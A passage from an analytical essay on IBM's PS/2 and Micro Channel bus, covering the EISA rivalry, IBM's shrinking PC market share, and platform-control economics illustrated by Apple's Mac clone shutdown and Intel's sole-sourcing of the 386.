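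Most customers had little use for that room at the time. A year later, after IBM had raised Micro Channel's rate to 40 megabytes per second, Michael Krieger of AST called the two buses "virtually equal" in InfoWorld (1989). Krieger worked for one of EISA's founders, but he pointed out that most computers' memory was too slow to take full advantage of either bus.

### How many Micro Channel computers did IBM sell?

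On the day of the EISA announcement, IBM told the Los Angeles Times that it had sold more than 2 million PS/2s, about half of them with Micro Channel. Other accounts give a total of 3 million for the same month. Both totals include the cheaper models with ISA slots, so they are weak evidence of demand for the new bus.

The higher total may be closer to the truth. Dataquest estimated that customers had 1.8 million Micro Channel computers by the end of 1988. If half of 3 million PS/2s had Micro Channel in September, IBM had sold 1.5 million of them, an average of about 88,000 a month. At that rate it would have reached 1.8 million by the end of December. If it had sold only 1 million by September, it would have needed to sell more than 200,000 a month to reach the same figure.

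Sales had started slowly. According to The Digital Antiquarian, IBM sold around 200,000 Micro Channel machines in the first six months, mostly to very large companies. United Airlines alone bought 40,000 while rebuilding its reservation system. Even on IBM's lower count, monthly sales roughly doubled over the following year. But Dataquest estimated that manufacturers had shipped nearly 33 million MS-DOS computers since 1983, so the Micro Channel machines were a small addition to the installed base.

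According to the blog The Digital Antiquarian, 66% of the business computers sold each month still used the old bus 17 months after the launch, and 20% used Micro Channel. Most of the rest were Apple Macintoshes. The blog does not name the survey behind these percentages, but Tech Monitor reported a similar ratio from StoreBoard, a firm that surveyed American computer dealers. StoreBoard found that computers with the old bus outsold Micro Channel machines by more than three to one in the second quarter of 1988.

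Micro Channel machines made up about a third of the 286 and 386 computers that dealers sold in 1987, according to an earlier StoreBoard survey reported by Tech Monitor. That figure seems more favorable to IBM, but it excludes less powerful computers, nearly all of which had the old bus, so the two surveys do not show that Micro Channel's share fell.

Both results reached the press through Compaq, which had an interest in publicizing them. A survey of dealers also leaves out computers that IBM sold directly to large companies, which were its best customers for the PS/2, so Micro Channel's share of all business sales may have been somewhat higher than 20%. Still, more than a year after the launch, most buyers were choosing the bus that IBM had tried to replace.

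### IBM's share of the market

Research firms measured IBM's share of the PC market in different ways, so their figures do not form a single series. The earliest is InfoCorp's estimate for June 1984, from a news report that year, reposted as *Atari Sues Amiga* (2018). The latest are 1995 estimates from Dataquest and International Data Corporation (IDC), in Tech Monitor's *PC shipment slowed in 1996 say IDC and Dataquest surveys*.

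| Period | IBM's share | What the research firm measured | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1984 | 39% | US sales by value, one month (InfoCorp) | *Atari Sues Amiga* |
| 1985 | 41% | Personal computer market (Dataquest) | Los Angeles Times |
| 1987 | 30% | Personal computer market (Dataquest) | Los Angeles Times |
| 1989 | 34.7% | Computers sold by about 650 US specialist stores (Audits & Surveys) | Tech Monitor |
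| 1989 | 17.9% | Worldwide market (Dataquest) | Tech Monitor |
| 1992 | 13.1% | Worldwide market (Dataquest) | Tech Monitor |
| 1993 | 13.6% | Worldwide market (Dataquest) | Tech Monitor |
| 1995 | 7.9% or 8.1% | Computers shipped worldwide (Dataquest and IDC) | Tech Monitor |

The two figures for 1989 show how much the method matters. Audits & Surveys counted only specialist stores, where IBM was strong, and left out Tandy, which sold through its own shops. In those stores IBM's share rose by 3.3 percentage points that year. Part of the fall from 13.6% in 1993 to about 8% in 1995 may also be due to a change of method, since *Market share of personal computer vendors* lists the 1993 figure as a share of revenue, while the 1995 estimates are based on the number of computers.

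Even one firm's estimates could change considerably. Dataquest changed its first estimate of the size of the 1992 world market by $11 billion within a few months, according to Tech Monitor.

It is safer to compare figures from the same research firm. Dataquest's figures for IBM's share fell by 11 points between 1985 and 1987, and its worldwide figures fell by nearly 5 points between 1989 and 1992. StoreBoard found that IBM's share of sales through American dealers was 13 points lower in the second quarter of 1988 than a year earlier, while Compaq's share of dealers' revenue rose from 22% to 25%. Compaq became the world's largest PC maker in 1994. It kept that position in 1995, when IBM came second with 4.8 million of the 59.7 million computers shipped, according to Dataquest's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995* (1996). IBM clearly lost a large part of its share over the decade,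 but these figures don't show how much it lost each year.

### What happened to Micro Channel and EISA

IBM made its first concession the day EISA was announced, when it introduced the PS/2 Model 30-286, which had a 286 processor and the AT's bus. Seventeen months earlier, IBM had told customers that this bus was obsolete. The analyst Richard Shaffer told the Los Angeles Times that IBM was in effect admitting it had been wrong to make the PS/2 incompatible.

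Many analysts still expected Micro Channel to win. Caroline Griffin of the Yankee Group, a research firm, doubted that nine competitors could quickly produce a sound product together, and pointed out that customers could already buy Micro Channel. The Christian Science Monitor's *IBM's 'bus' arrives, but some buyers may wait for the next one* quotes her as saying the announcement left buyers "in a massive state of confusion."

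In June 1989 Dataquest wrote that IBM "holds the winning hand." It doubted that customers needed compatibility as much as EISA's supporters claimed. Companies usually gave old computers to other employees with the cards still inside, so they had few spare cards for new ones. New computers also had built-in circuits that did the work of many old cards. Dataquest predicted that customers would have 4.9 million Micro Channel machines by the end of 1990 and that EISA would shrink to a niche.

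Dataquest was right that EISA would remain a niche. The first EISA machines appeared in late 1989, and their makers concentrated on fast disk storage for servers, computers shared by many users at once, according to PC World's *Can EISA Live Up To MCA* (1990). EISA did fairly well in servers, where a faster bus was worth paying for, but few people bought it for desktop use.

About four years after Micro Channel's launch, neither bus had won a significant share of the market, according to *System Bus or System Bottleneck?*. Flynn had predicted in 1988 that buyers would gain little from either bus until they had OS/2 and programs written for it, which she thought would take two or three years. Meanwhile, ISA computers were fast enough for most office work and cost less.

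IBM became more accommodating. In October 1990 it helped found the Micro Channel Developers Association, a group for sharing technical information and discussing how the bus should develop. Membership cost $2,500 a year. The association invited EISA's makers, including Compaq, to join. Olivetti was among its 14 original members, and NEC joined a month later. By early 1992 it had 92 members. IBM also brought out 386-based PS/2s with ISA slots. Chet Heath, Micro Channel's chief designer, had assured PC Magazine in 1988 that IBM would never make an EISA machine, but the company eventually sold a few servers with EISA.

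Most desktop users did not need a 32-bit bus until the early 1990s. By then Intel had developed a newer one, PCI (Peripheral Component Interconnect), which replaced both EISA and Micro Channel. ISA cards did not fit PCI slots, but manufacturers usually put both kinds in the same computer, and ISA slots remained common into the late 1990s, so customers could keep their old cards and buy PCI cards only when they needed the speed.

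Wells American, a small manufacturer, had tried the same approach with Micro Channel in 1988. Smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 118* discusses the company's CompuStar, which could hold both ISA and Micro Channel cards. PCI's success suggests that customers would accept an incompatible slot if they could keep the old ones.

IBM discontinued the PS/2 in July 1995, though it kept using Micro Channel in larger computers for a while. By then clone makers had adopted several other parts of the PS/2, including its VGA graphics, high-density 3.5-inch disks, and small round keyboard and mouse connectors. An office could use all of these without replacing its ISA cards.

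## Did the PS/2 strategy cost IBM control of the market?

IBM lost sales because of its PS/2 strategy, which probably also hastened the end of its power to set PC standards. But IBM's position was already weakening before the launch, and no new bus could have given it the profits that Microsoft and Intel later earned.

In the usual, simpler account, IBM lost its dominance by trying to make it complete. The Digital Antiquarian calls the PS/2 story a "classic tale of overweening arrogance" and dates the loss to September 13, 1988, when the nine clone makers announced EISA. Compaq's Rod Canion had already given the press an easy way to tell this story by comparing Micro Channel to New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola launched in 1985 and soon backed away from. CNN's *Moneyline* opened its report on EISA with a shot of soda bottles on a production line.

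The comparison with Coca-Cola leaves out IBM's main difficulty. When IBM dropped most of the PC/AT line, anyone who still wanted such a machine could buy one from Compaq or a dozen other companies. Coca-Cola could win customers back by reviving the old Coke because no other company could sell it.

IBM lost three separate kinds of control over the PC market: its share of computer sales, its power to decide what the next PC would look like, and the largest part of the profit. If overreach was the cause, all three should have held up until the PS/2 launched in April 1987 and fallen afterward. IBM's share of sales through American dealers did fall in the year to mid-1988. But Dataquest estimated that its market share had already dropped by 11 percentage points between 1985 and 1987, and the PS/2 was on sale for only the last nine months of that period.

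### Had IBM already lost control by 1986?

IBM says that its dominance in PCs "had withered" by 1986. In Chapter Fourteen of *Accidental Empires*, his history of the industry, the journalist Robert Cringely concludes more bluntly that IBM had fallen behind for good. He points out that Compaq took a year to clone the original PC and six months to clone the PC/AT, then released a 386 machine before IBM did.

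Carliss Baldwin, a business scholar, explains why IBM's delay did so much harm. After losing badly to Japanese competitors in memory chips in the late 1970s, American chip makers committed themselves to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would double every 18 months to two years. A computer maker with a profitable model would rather wait before replacing it. But Intel was going to sell the 386 on its own schedule to whoever wanted it, so when IBM waited, Compaq launched a 386 computer first.

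*Platform control during battles for market dominance* (den Hartigh, Ortt and colleagues, 2016) treats 1986 as the year the IBM PC platform won its contest with Apple. This is consistent with Cringely's view because the paper measures the whole family of compatible machines, which was taking over the market while IBM was losing share.

Still, IBM's lateness with one processor did not mean it had lost the power to set standards. IBM was weaker in 1987 than it had been in 1984, but its competitors still thought they might have to follow it. In 1988 Dell, Tandy and Olivetti were preparing Micro Channel computers in case IBM's bus prevailed, and as late as June 1989 Dataquest still expected that it would. The Wall Street Journal described EISA as an attempt to take the power to set PC standards away from IBM, which implies that IBM still had it.

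### The parts that belonged to Microsoft and Intel

Another explanation is that IBM lost control because of the suppliers it chose in 1980. *How open is open enough?* (West, 2003) compares who owned the main layers of several computers in 1990. IBM's mainframe ran an IBM operating system on an IBM processor. The PS/2 and Compaq's Deskpro both ran Microsoft's MS-DOS on Intel's 386.

West thinks no PC maker was likely to dominate, because the compatible machines all ran the same programs and customers could easily switch between them. By his account, IBM spent billions of dollars on proprietary technology over the next decade without regaining the lead. IBM had established its platform but not kept it, and West cites a 1993 argument by Charles Morris and Charles Ferguson that a company earns the returns from a proprietary platform if it can do both.

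Baldwin makes a more general version of this argument in *Design rules, volume 2*, which says that the surplus from a system of complementary parts goes to the owners of those that are both unique and essential. Micro Channel was unique but not essential, because customers could run the same programs on a computer without it, whereas they needed the operating system and the processor. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) call such an arrangement *divided technical leadership*, in which different companies lead in different parts of one platform and competition increases as a result. Michael Borrus and John Zysman called the new order "Wintelism," after Windows and Intel. Kim follows them in describing Microsoft and Intel as its most obvious winners.

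If these scholars are right, winning the contest over the bus should not have given anyone control of the PC. The record fits this well, since Compaq and its allies defeated Micro Channel but gained no lasting power over the platform from EISA. Baldwin and two colleagues mapped the stock market value of the computer industry at five-year intervals. IBM accounted for more than half of it in 1985 and was still the largest company in 1990. By 1995 Microsoft was first, IBM second and Intel third. These are values for whole companies, so part of IBM's decline reflects its mainframe business.

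Microsoft's and Intel's position helps explain where the profit went, but it cannot explain why IBM lost sales to Compaq, which bought the same parts from the same suppliers.

It is also unclear whether IBM should have made those parts itself. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute that criticism to hindsight. In 1980 several companies were working on computers for corporate users, including Apple with the Apple III, and IBM had little time to set the standard. Some observers thought IBM's normal engineering process would have taken two or three years just to reach decisions. A PC built entirely from IBM parts might have arrived too late to become a platform.

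The same scholars point out that Microsoft eventually did impose a proprietary standard on the PC, with Windows. Customers were therefore not opposed to proprietary standards as such. Microsoft kept behaving like a supplier in an open market until Windows had won, whereas IBM tried to use an owner's powers while its customers could still buy the old design elsewhere.

### Prices and the wait for OS/2

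Reviewers in 1987 complained mostly about the price. According to The Digital Antiquarian, the PS/2 started at $2,295 without a monitor, the best models cost almost $7,000, and insiders estimated IBM's profit margin at 40% or more. The more expensive models came with a megabyte of memory, but MS-DOS could use only 640 kilobytes. Customers who wanted to use the rest had to wait for OS/2 and pay about $800 for it. OS/2's graphical interface, Presentation Manager, came even later.

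If the missing software had been the main obstacle, sales should have picked up once it appeared. The Digital Antiquarian says OS/2 and Presentation Manager were both available about 17 months after the launch, when Micro Channel machines made up only 20% of business sales. This test is imperfect because OS/2 was itself expensive and few programs used it.

Price alone does not explain the result either. Like the PS/2, Compaq's Deskpro 386 was expensive and ran MS-DOS, but it sold well. Business customers would evidently pay a great deal for a faster computer that worked with their existing expansion cards. Price probably hurt the PS/2 Models 50 and 60 more, because they had the older 286 processor and competed with cheap copies of the PC/AT.

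### A PC business inside a mainframe company

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson place the cause inside IBM, two years before the PS/2. Companies often save money by running related businesses that share a brand, a sales force or a factory. Economists call these savings economies of scope. *Diseconomies of scope* arise when two businesses have to share something that each needs in a different form.

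At first IBM avoided the problem by keeping its PC business separate. In 1980 the chief executive, Frank Cary, let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, operate independently and report directly to him. Senior managers elsewhere in IBM could object to the group's plans, but they had to travel to headquarters immediately to defend the objection, and over the next year nobody did. The group bought parts from outside companies when IBM's own divisions were slower or more expensive, and it sold the PC through Sears and ComputerLand. By 1984 it had revenues of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own.

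The PC division's size made its differences from the rest of IBM harder to tolerate. IBM was now selling PCs and mainframes to the same customers under the same name. In 1983 it launched the PCjr, a cheaper home computer, which sold poorly and had a keyboard that people ridiculed. Later the only supplier of the PC/AT's hard disks had quality problems. Managers in the mainframe business complained that such failures were damaging IBM's reputation for reliability, which they depended on to sell large systems. IBM's salespeople, meanwhile, earned no commission when a customer bought a PC from Sears.

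Bresnahan and colleagues describe IBM's reputation as a "necessarily shared" asset. The PC business needed IBM to be known for speed and openness, while the mainframe business needed it to be known for reliability and careful, long-planned upgrades. No reorganization short of selling the PC business could have resolved this conflict.

IBM settled the conflict in favor of mainframes. Don Estridge, who ran the PC business, lost his direct line to the chief executive in 1983. In January 1985 another division took over sales to retail dealers, and William Lowe soon replaced Estridge. That June IBM moved 200 executives from Florida to offices near its headquarters in New York State. Cringely says in *Chapter Seven* that Estridge's new post, vice president of worldwide manufacturing, was a place to put a man who had succeeded by breaking the company's rules. IBM had taken the PC business away from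 Estridge some months before he died in a plane crash in 1985, although many people later blamed his death for the more controlling approach IBM took with the PS/2, according to The Digital Antiquarian.

From 1985, IBM put new PCs through the same internal reviews as its other products. They were reliable but expensive, and came out later than competitors' machines. Bresnahan and colleagues say that managers of large systems valued Micro Channel highly because it would help PCs use data stored on mainframes. Most PC buyers did not need that yet.

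If this explanation is right, the trouble should have begun around 1985, and IBM's delay with the 386 is good evidence that it did. Sales figures are less helpful because the PC/AT sold well in 1985 and 1986, and Bresnahan and colleagues acknowledge that IBM saw few signs of damage in its revenue before the PS/2. They think IBM's strong brand hid the problem. They also date the PS/2 to 1988 instead of 1987, which makes the decline look slower than it was.

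The history of the bus only partly fits their argument. Chet Heath's team began work on Micro Channel in 1983 to reduce radio noise, when the PC business still made many of its own decisions. The influence of the mainframe divisions therefore explains how IBM used Micro Channel in 1987, as a proprietary replacement for the old bus, better than it explains why IBM designed a new bus.

As Bresnahan and colleagues summarize his view, the economist Richard Langlois instead thinks IBM's managers were applying ideas from the mainframe business to a market where those ideas did not work. On that view, managers who understood PCs better could have kept the business healthy inside IBM. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that even excellent managers had to choose between harming PCs and harming mainframes, which earned far more. The committee that made these decisions left few written records, so it is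 hard to tell whether IBM made a mistake or a reasonable sacrifice.

### What if IBM had kept the old slots or charged less?

IBM's European business kept selling the PC/AT after IBM withdrew it in the United States, and the machine continued to sell well. Paul Carroll, who covered IBM for The Wall Street Journal, reported this in a 1993 book that Bresnahan and colleagues cite. The European sales are a rough test of what would have happened if IBM had kept selling its old design in the United States. Some American customers who bought a clone in 1987 would probably have bought an AT from IBM if they could.

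A new 32-bit bus that accepted ISA cards would not have helped IBM much. EISA was such a bus, and few people paid extra for it on a desktop computer. IBM would have gained mainly by not giving its rivals a reason to organize. They would still have sold cheaper machines and, unless IBM worked faster, released computers with new Intel processors first. Compatibility might have slowed the fall in IBM's share and let IBM, rather than Intel, define the bus that eventually replaced ISA.

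Bresnahan and colleagues describe two positions IBM could have aimed for. One was like Intel's in processors, with some competition from clones but large returns from controlling the hardware design. The more ambitious one was like Microsoft's in operating systems, with control of standards for the whole PC industry. Either would have required IBM to remain the leading manufacturer, which depended on speed and price at least as much as on the bus.

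Lower royalties would probably have changed little, since the EISA group's main complaint was the loss of compatibility. Cheaper licenses might have produced more Micro Channel clones, but few customers wanted them.

Lower prices might have attracted more buyers, but IBM would have earned much less on each computer. If a PS/2 with Micro Channel sold for $7,000 and the reported 40% margin was correct, IBM spent $4,200 on each machine and kept $2,800. At a 20% margin, it could have charged $5,250, a quarter less, but it would have kept only $1,050. It would have had to sell almost 2.7 times as many computers to make the same amount. A price cut was unlikely to increase sales that much, because clone makers could respond with cuts of their own.

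### What IBM gained from the PS/2

Much of the PS/2's design outlasted its bus. Clone makers copied its VGA graphics and its keyboard and mouse connectors, and the 72-pin memory module it introduced, a small plug-in board of memory chips, became standard. In its company history, IBM calls the line a success "in that way, at least."

An example from Baldwin's work on modular design helps explain why these parts caught on and Micro Channel did not. In the example, a computer has four components, and each gets a new design that is equally likely to be worth $20 more or $20 less than the old one. If customers can choose each component separately, they take the improvements and keep the old version of the rest, for an average gain of $10 per component, or $40 in total. If they have to take all four new designs or none, a bad component can cancel out a good one, and the average gain is $15.

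IBM bundled better graphics and a new bus in its faster PS/2s. Clone makers copied the graphics but kept the older ISA bus.

VGA's success also shows that IBM could still set a standard in 1987 when other companies could adopt it cheaply and customers lost nothing by it. But setting that standard did little for IBM's sales, because customers could buy VGA hardware from its competitors.

IBM did earn money from its competitors through patent licenses. Companies such as Mitac and Compaq kept paying whether or not anyone bought a PS/2, so in this respect the tougher licensing policy worked. But IBM made much less from a royalty on a clone than from selling its own computer. At the 3% rate Mitac paid on its American sales, a $5,000 clone would bring IBM $150, so IBM would need royalties on about 19 clones to equal the $2,800 it might have made on one $7,000 PS/2.

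### Did the PS/2 cause IBM's loss in 1993?

IBM's loss of about $8 billion in 1993 is only weakly connected to the PS/2, though accounts of the PS/2 often end with it. The Digital Antiquarian mentions the loss directly after the story of EISA, as an example of the hard times IBM faced once it had to compete on equal terms.

The mainframe business had a much larger part in IBM's 1993 result. In the early 1990s customers began moving work from large systems to smaller ones, a possibility that IBM's large-systems managers had denied throughout the 1980s. Bresnahan and colleagues say the competition came more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC companies. IBM still led in mainframes, but that position had lost value. Restructuring charges, the one-time costs of closing facilities and cutting jobs, also had a large effect on the 1993 result.

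PCs did contribute indirectly. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe *indirect entry*, in which a young platform grows by serving new customers and later takes business from an older one. Networks of small computers took business from the mainframe this way, and would have done so whether the PCs had Micro Channel or ISA slots.

A stronger PC business would have brought IBM more profit, but not nearly enough to cover its other losses. At a 10% profit margin, the PC business would have needed sales of $80 billion, about 20 times its 1984 sales, to offset $8 billion in losses. IBM kept making PCs for another 11 years, until it agreed in 2004 to sell the business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

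## When can a platform owner tighten control and keep its builders?

IBM had so many problems in 1987 that we cannot tell from the PS/2 alone when tighter control drives builders away. Other platform owners have tightened control and done well. Intel stopped letting other chip makers produce its newest processor, the 386, and in 1997 Apple moved to end the licenses that let other companies make Macintosh computers. Both kept their platforms, mainly because the customers and builders they still wanted had no better alternative.

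### What a builder compares

A builder can weigh what it expects to earn on the platform against what it could earn elsewhere. Call its yearly earnings on the platform *v* and the share that the owner takes *r*. There is a chance *h* that the owner will cut the builder off, which would cost it *K*. Elsewhere the builder would earn *w*, but moving there has a switching cost, *S*. The builder stays if

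(1 − r)v − hK ≥ w − S

Suppose a builder earns $100,000 a year and the owner takes 5%, leaving $95,000. The builder thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner will cut it off, which would cost it $50,000. That is an expected loss of $5,000, so staying is worth $90,000. If the builder could earn $85,000 elsewhere but would spend $10,000 to switch, leaving is worth $75,000, so it stays. The owner could raise its share to 20% before the builder would do as well by leaving.

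Now suppose the owner's rivals agree on a shared standard. Many companies support it, so the builder could earn 95 on it. The builder's existing products mostly work with the new standard, so switching costs only 2. Leaving is now worth 93, so the builder leaves, even though the owner has changed nothing. To keep the builder, the owner would have to cut its share to 2%, or persuade the builder that the risk of a cutoff is 4% instead of 10%.

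The same royalty can drive away one builder and keep another. Mitac's 3% rate would take 60% of the profit of a clone maker with a 5% margin, but only 15% for one with a 20% margin. In the example, staying under that royalty is worth 35 to the first and 80 to the second. If leaving is worth 75 to both, only the first leaves.

Switching costs may only delay a departure, because a builder pays them once and earns the higher income every year. Suppose a builder earns 90 a year on the platform, could earn 92 elsewhere, and would spend 10 to switch. Over one year, it would make 82 by leaving and 90 by staying. But moving gains it 2 every year, so it recovers the switching cost in five years. Ignoring interest, it should leave if it expects to be in business longer than that.

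New builders have no such cost. If a rule change raises the risk of a cutoff from 10% to 25%, being on the platform is worth 82.5. An existing builder that would get 75 by leaving stays, but a newcomer that could earn 85 elsewhere does not join. An owner could therefore stop new builders from joining and still see no departures for years.

Switching costs worked against IBM in 1987 because clone makers could avoid them by staying with ISA instead of following IBM to Micro Channel. Some companies, such as Tandy, sold both kinds of computer, an option the simple rule leaves out.

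### Why nobody wants to leave first

The builder in the example could earn 95 on the shared standard only if other companies moved too. If it left alone, it would find few customers and few compatible products. Suppose it would then earn 70 and pay 10 to switch, leaving it with 60. Staying is worth 90, and leaving with everybody else is worth 93. Every builder therefore wants to leave only if the others do too.

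In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether this could trap an industry in an inferior standard. They found that it could not if the companies all wanted the same thing and had complete information. If the companies decide one after another, the last one gains by switching once the others have switched. The company before it can predict this, so it switches too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first company.

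That reasoning fails when companies are unsure what the others want, and an industry can then stay with the worse standard. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*. In the example, a builder gets 90 by staying. If it leaves, it gets 93 if the rest follow and 60 if they don't. Because it would gain only 3 or lose 30, it should wait unless it is about 91% sure that the others will follow, even if it thinks they probably will.

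A consortium reduces the doubt because its members announce the move together, so each can see who else is going before it spends much money. The announcement also lets customers and suppliers start to prepare, which raises each member's expected earnings. If the members write the specification themselves, as EISA's founders did, they can also keep their old products usable and so lower their switching costs.

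Competitors find it hard to form such groups. The company with the best alternative gives up part of its lead by sharing it, which helped defeat the clone makers' 1986 attempt. Announcing a group also doesn't bind its members, and most of EISA's founders were prepared to sell Micro Channel machines too.

Inertia helps whichever standard people already use, whoever owns it. In 1987 that standard was ISA, and IBM was asking everyone else to move to Micro Channel. Each clone maker could ignore Micro Channel on its own by staying with ISA, and they needed a consortium only to create EISA.

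### Who profits when a product is easy to copy?

How much a platform owner can charge builders depends on what they cannot get from anyone else. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why inventors often lose the profits from their inventions to other companies. If a product is hard to copy, because the law protects it or the technology is difficult to work out, the inventor has time to correct a poor design and find partners. If copying is easy and buyers have settled on a design, companies compete on price, and much of the profit goes to whoever controls the *complementary assets*, the other things needed to make and sell the product, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

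EMI, a British company, introduced its CAT scanner in the United States in 1973. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was slow to provide. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had service departments. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the failure of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

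Teece's example of strong control comes from petrochemicals. A company that licenses a chemical process to a plant may also supply the catalyst. The catalyst's important properties depend on its structure, which the plant's owner cannot reproduce by analyzing a sample. If the plant breaks the terms, the licensor can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close. By contrast, clone makers in 1987 did not need anything that IBM supplied.

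Investments that suit only one partner keep existing builders in place but make a cautious company less willing to join, because they raise both the switching cost, S, and the loss from a cutoff, K. Teece calls an asset *specialized* if it depends on a particular innovation. A port built for shipping containers is specialized, but a truck that carries them is not very specialized, because its owner can cheaply convert it to a flatbed.

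Teece thought IBM had overcome that reluctance with the original PC. By IBM's estimate, outside companies had at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the PC by mid-1983, and IBM had not needed contracts to get them. Software companies trusted IBM's name. They also expected clones, which meant their business "would not be solely dependent on IBM." If that is right, builders had invested in IBM's platform partly because they expected the clones IBM was trying to restrict in 1987.

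The scarce asset is hard to identify in advance. Teece quotes someone in the industry who thought computer retailers held the power, because manufacturers were competing for shelf space. Teece also thought that Intel no longer led technologically, and quotes its chief executive, Gordon Moore, saying it was hard to tell which of the ten largest chip companies was ahead. Within a few years Intel's processor was one of the two most valuable parts of the PC. A useful prediction has to name the scarce part beforehand, because afterward anyone can say that the company with the profits must have owned it.

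### Granting access and giving up control

An owner can let outside companies build for its platform without letting them decide how it develops. The economist Kevin Boudreau compared these two kinds of openness in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (2010), using data on 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. He measured how quickly new devices appeared as owners gave independent hardware companies more access to their systems. He looked separately at owners that also gave up some control of the operating system.

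Greater access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times, depending on how much access the owner granted and how. Giving up control as well sped up development further, but this effect was about a tenth as large.

These results suggest an owner can get most of the benefit of openness while keeping control. They are weaker evidence about an owner that takes access away, because builders that have already invested may respond differently from those deciding whether to join. Owners also chose their own policies, and may have opened their systems when they already expected them to grow. Having many new devices is good for customers but does not necessarily make the owner more money.

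Boudreau's later study of the same industry, *Platform Boundary Choices & Governance*, found that most of the successful owners opened up to outside developers while still coordinating the whole system. IBM took a similar approach with the PS/2, welcoming card makers while trying to restrict clones. That approach was reasonable for a company that controlled its platform's main parts, but IBM didn't control them.

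### Apple ends the Macintosh clones

Apple could stop clones more easily than IBM could. IBM's BIOS had been short and easy to study. The Macintosh depended on a lot of complex system software, much of it stored in chips, and no company had managed to copy all of it, so companies that wanted to sell a fully compatible Macintosh needed Apple's permission.

From 1995 Apple licensed Power Computing, Motorola, UMAX and others to make Mac clones, hoping that cheaper machines would bring in new customers. Apple executives explained why they were ending the program at a press conference in September 1997. According to *Fool Conference Call Synopsis* (Tidwell, 1997), Apple earned a license fee of about $50 on each clone. Selling a $3,000 computer of its own at a 25% margin earned it a gross profit of $750. Licensing therefore increased Apple's gross profit only if fewer than one clone in 15 replaced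 an Apple sale.

Apple said that about 99% of clone sales went to people who already used Macintoshes. Without clones, some of these buyers might have kept their old machines or bought Windows computers, so probably fewer than 99% of clone sales replaced an Apple sale. But even if only half did, Apple would have lost an average of $325 per clone. Total Macintosh shipments also fell. Apple shipped about 4.5 million in 1995, while Apple and the clone makers together shipped about 3.5 million in 1997, by Apple's estimate.

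Apple asked its clone makers for higher fees to cover part of its research and marketing, and they refused. Most of their licenses did not cover Apple's next operating system, which Apple had planned to call Mac OS 7.7 but released as Mac OS 8. Apple also declined to license its new hardware designs. The clone makers could keep selling their existing machines, but these would soon be out of date.

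Power Computing had a stronger contract, with rights to Mac OS 7 until about 2002, so Apple bought the company's license, customer list and other main assets. Apple (1997) valued the deal at $100 million in stock. Power Computing had sales of about $400 million a year. At a 25% margin, Apple would recover the price in one year if it captured all of those sales, or in two years if it captured half.

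The clone makers did not organize an effective response. In August 1997 Power Computing's president, Joel Kocher, tried to start a mass protest at the Macworld trade show in Boston, but the audience did not join in, according to *Apple Eliminates the Top Clone Vendor*, a magazine report from that year. Kocher wanted to sue Apple and resigned when the board preferred to negotiate. Even if the clone makers had agreed on a plan, they could not have created an alternative, because only Apple could supply the Macintosh software. They could build Windows computers instead, but Macintosh users could not switch to those without changing programs.

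Apple's *Form 10-K* (1997), its annual report to American regulators, attributes its recent sales partly to customers' reluctance to pay the costs of changing platforms. Ending Macintosh cloning did not add to those costs. Customers could keep their programs, and Apple promised to keep supporting Power Computing's customers. Microsoft had also committed to releasing Office for the Macintosh for five more years, and that mattered more to most users than who made the computer.

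Apple was struggling when it made the decision. Its share of the world market fell from 5.7% in 1996 to 3.6% in 1997, and it lost more than $1 billion that year. In fiscal 1998 it earned $309 million, its first annual profit since 1995 (CNN Money, 1998). Profits rose to $601 million in 1999 and $786 million in 2000 (Apple, 2000).

The end of the clones does not explain all of Apple's recovery. Apple had also been cutting costs, and it sold 278,000 of its new iMacs in their first six weeks. Its revenue was still lower in 1998 than in 1997. Even so, the recovery shows that a company can remove other manufacturers from its platform without losing the platform, even when the company is small and in financial trouble.

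### Intel keeps the 386 to itself

Intel imposed its restriction from a stronger position. Chip makers traditionally licensed their designs to a *second source*, another manufacturer that could supply the same part. Microprocessor Report (2009), discussing a talk by the historian Richard Tedlow, notes that large customers and government agencies often insisted on one. A second source protected a computer maker if the original supplier had factory problems or raised its prices. AMD had been a second source for Intel's earlier processors, but in 1986 Intel decided to be the only supplier of the 386.

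Customers were not obviously going to accept this at the time. Intel's Dave House recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) that the family of chips that included the 386 had not been Intel's main product line in its early days. IBM had the most power of any customer to demand a second source, but it was in no hurry to use the chip. Compaq was eager to use it and went ahead without a second source.

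The risk to computer makers was real. Intel could not make enough 386s at first, and Tech Monitor reported that people in the industry believed IBM, Compaq and PCs Limited (later Dell) were getting all they wanted while smaller customers in the Far East got none. Chips and Technologies complained that it could not sell its 386 chip sets to companies that had no processors. An Intel official, Gene Meieran, defended the policy and said that relying on a single source would become more important in the industry.

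Computer makers stayed with Intel because the 386 ran the programs their customers already had. Motorola also made 32-bit processors, but a PC maker that chose one would have lost those programs. In terms of the builder's rule, Intel raised the risk of staying, but leaving was worth so little that hardly anyone could justify it.

Intel had to defend its decision in a long dispute with AMD, which believed that a ten-year agreement to exchange technology entitled it to the 386. In 1990 the arbitrator ruled that it did not, because AMD had failed to produce the designs it was supposed to offer in exchange. A later ruling gave AMD some rights to the chip. Slater, in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights*, called that ruling "a moral victory of sorts" for AMD but a far better result for Intel than many had expected.

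By then AMD had its own 386 on the market. It won customers quickly, especially in the Far East, where Intel had not met demand. American computer makers liked its higher speed, and some wanted an alternative to Intel. So Intel's customers had not become loyal during the years when they had no choice. But Intel had used those years to bring out the faster 486, and Motorola had run into problems with its own newer chips.

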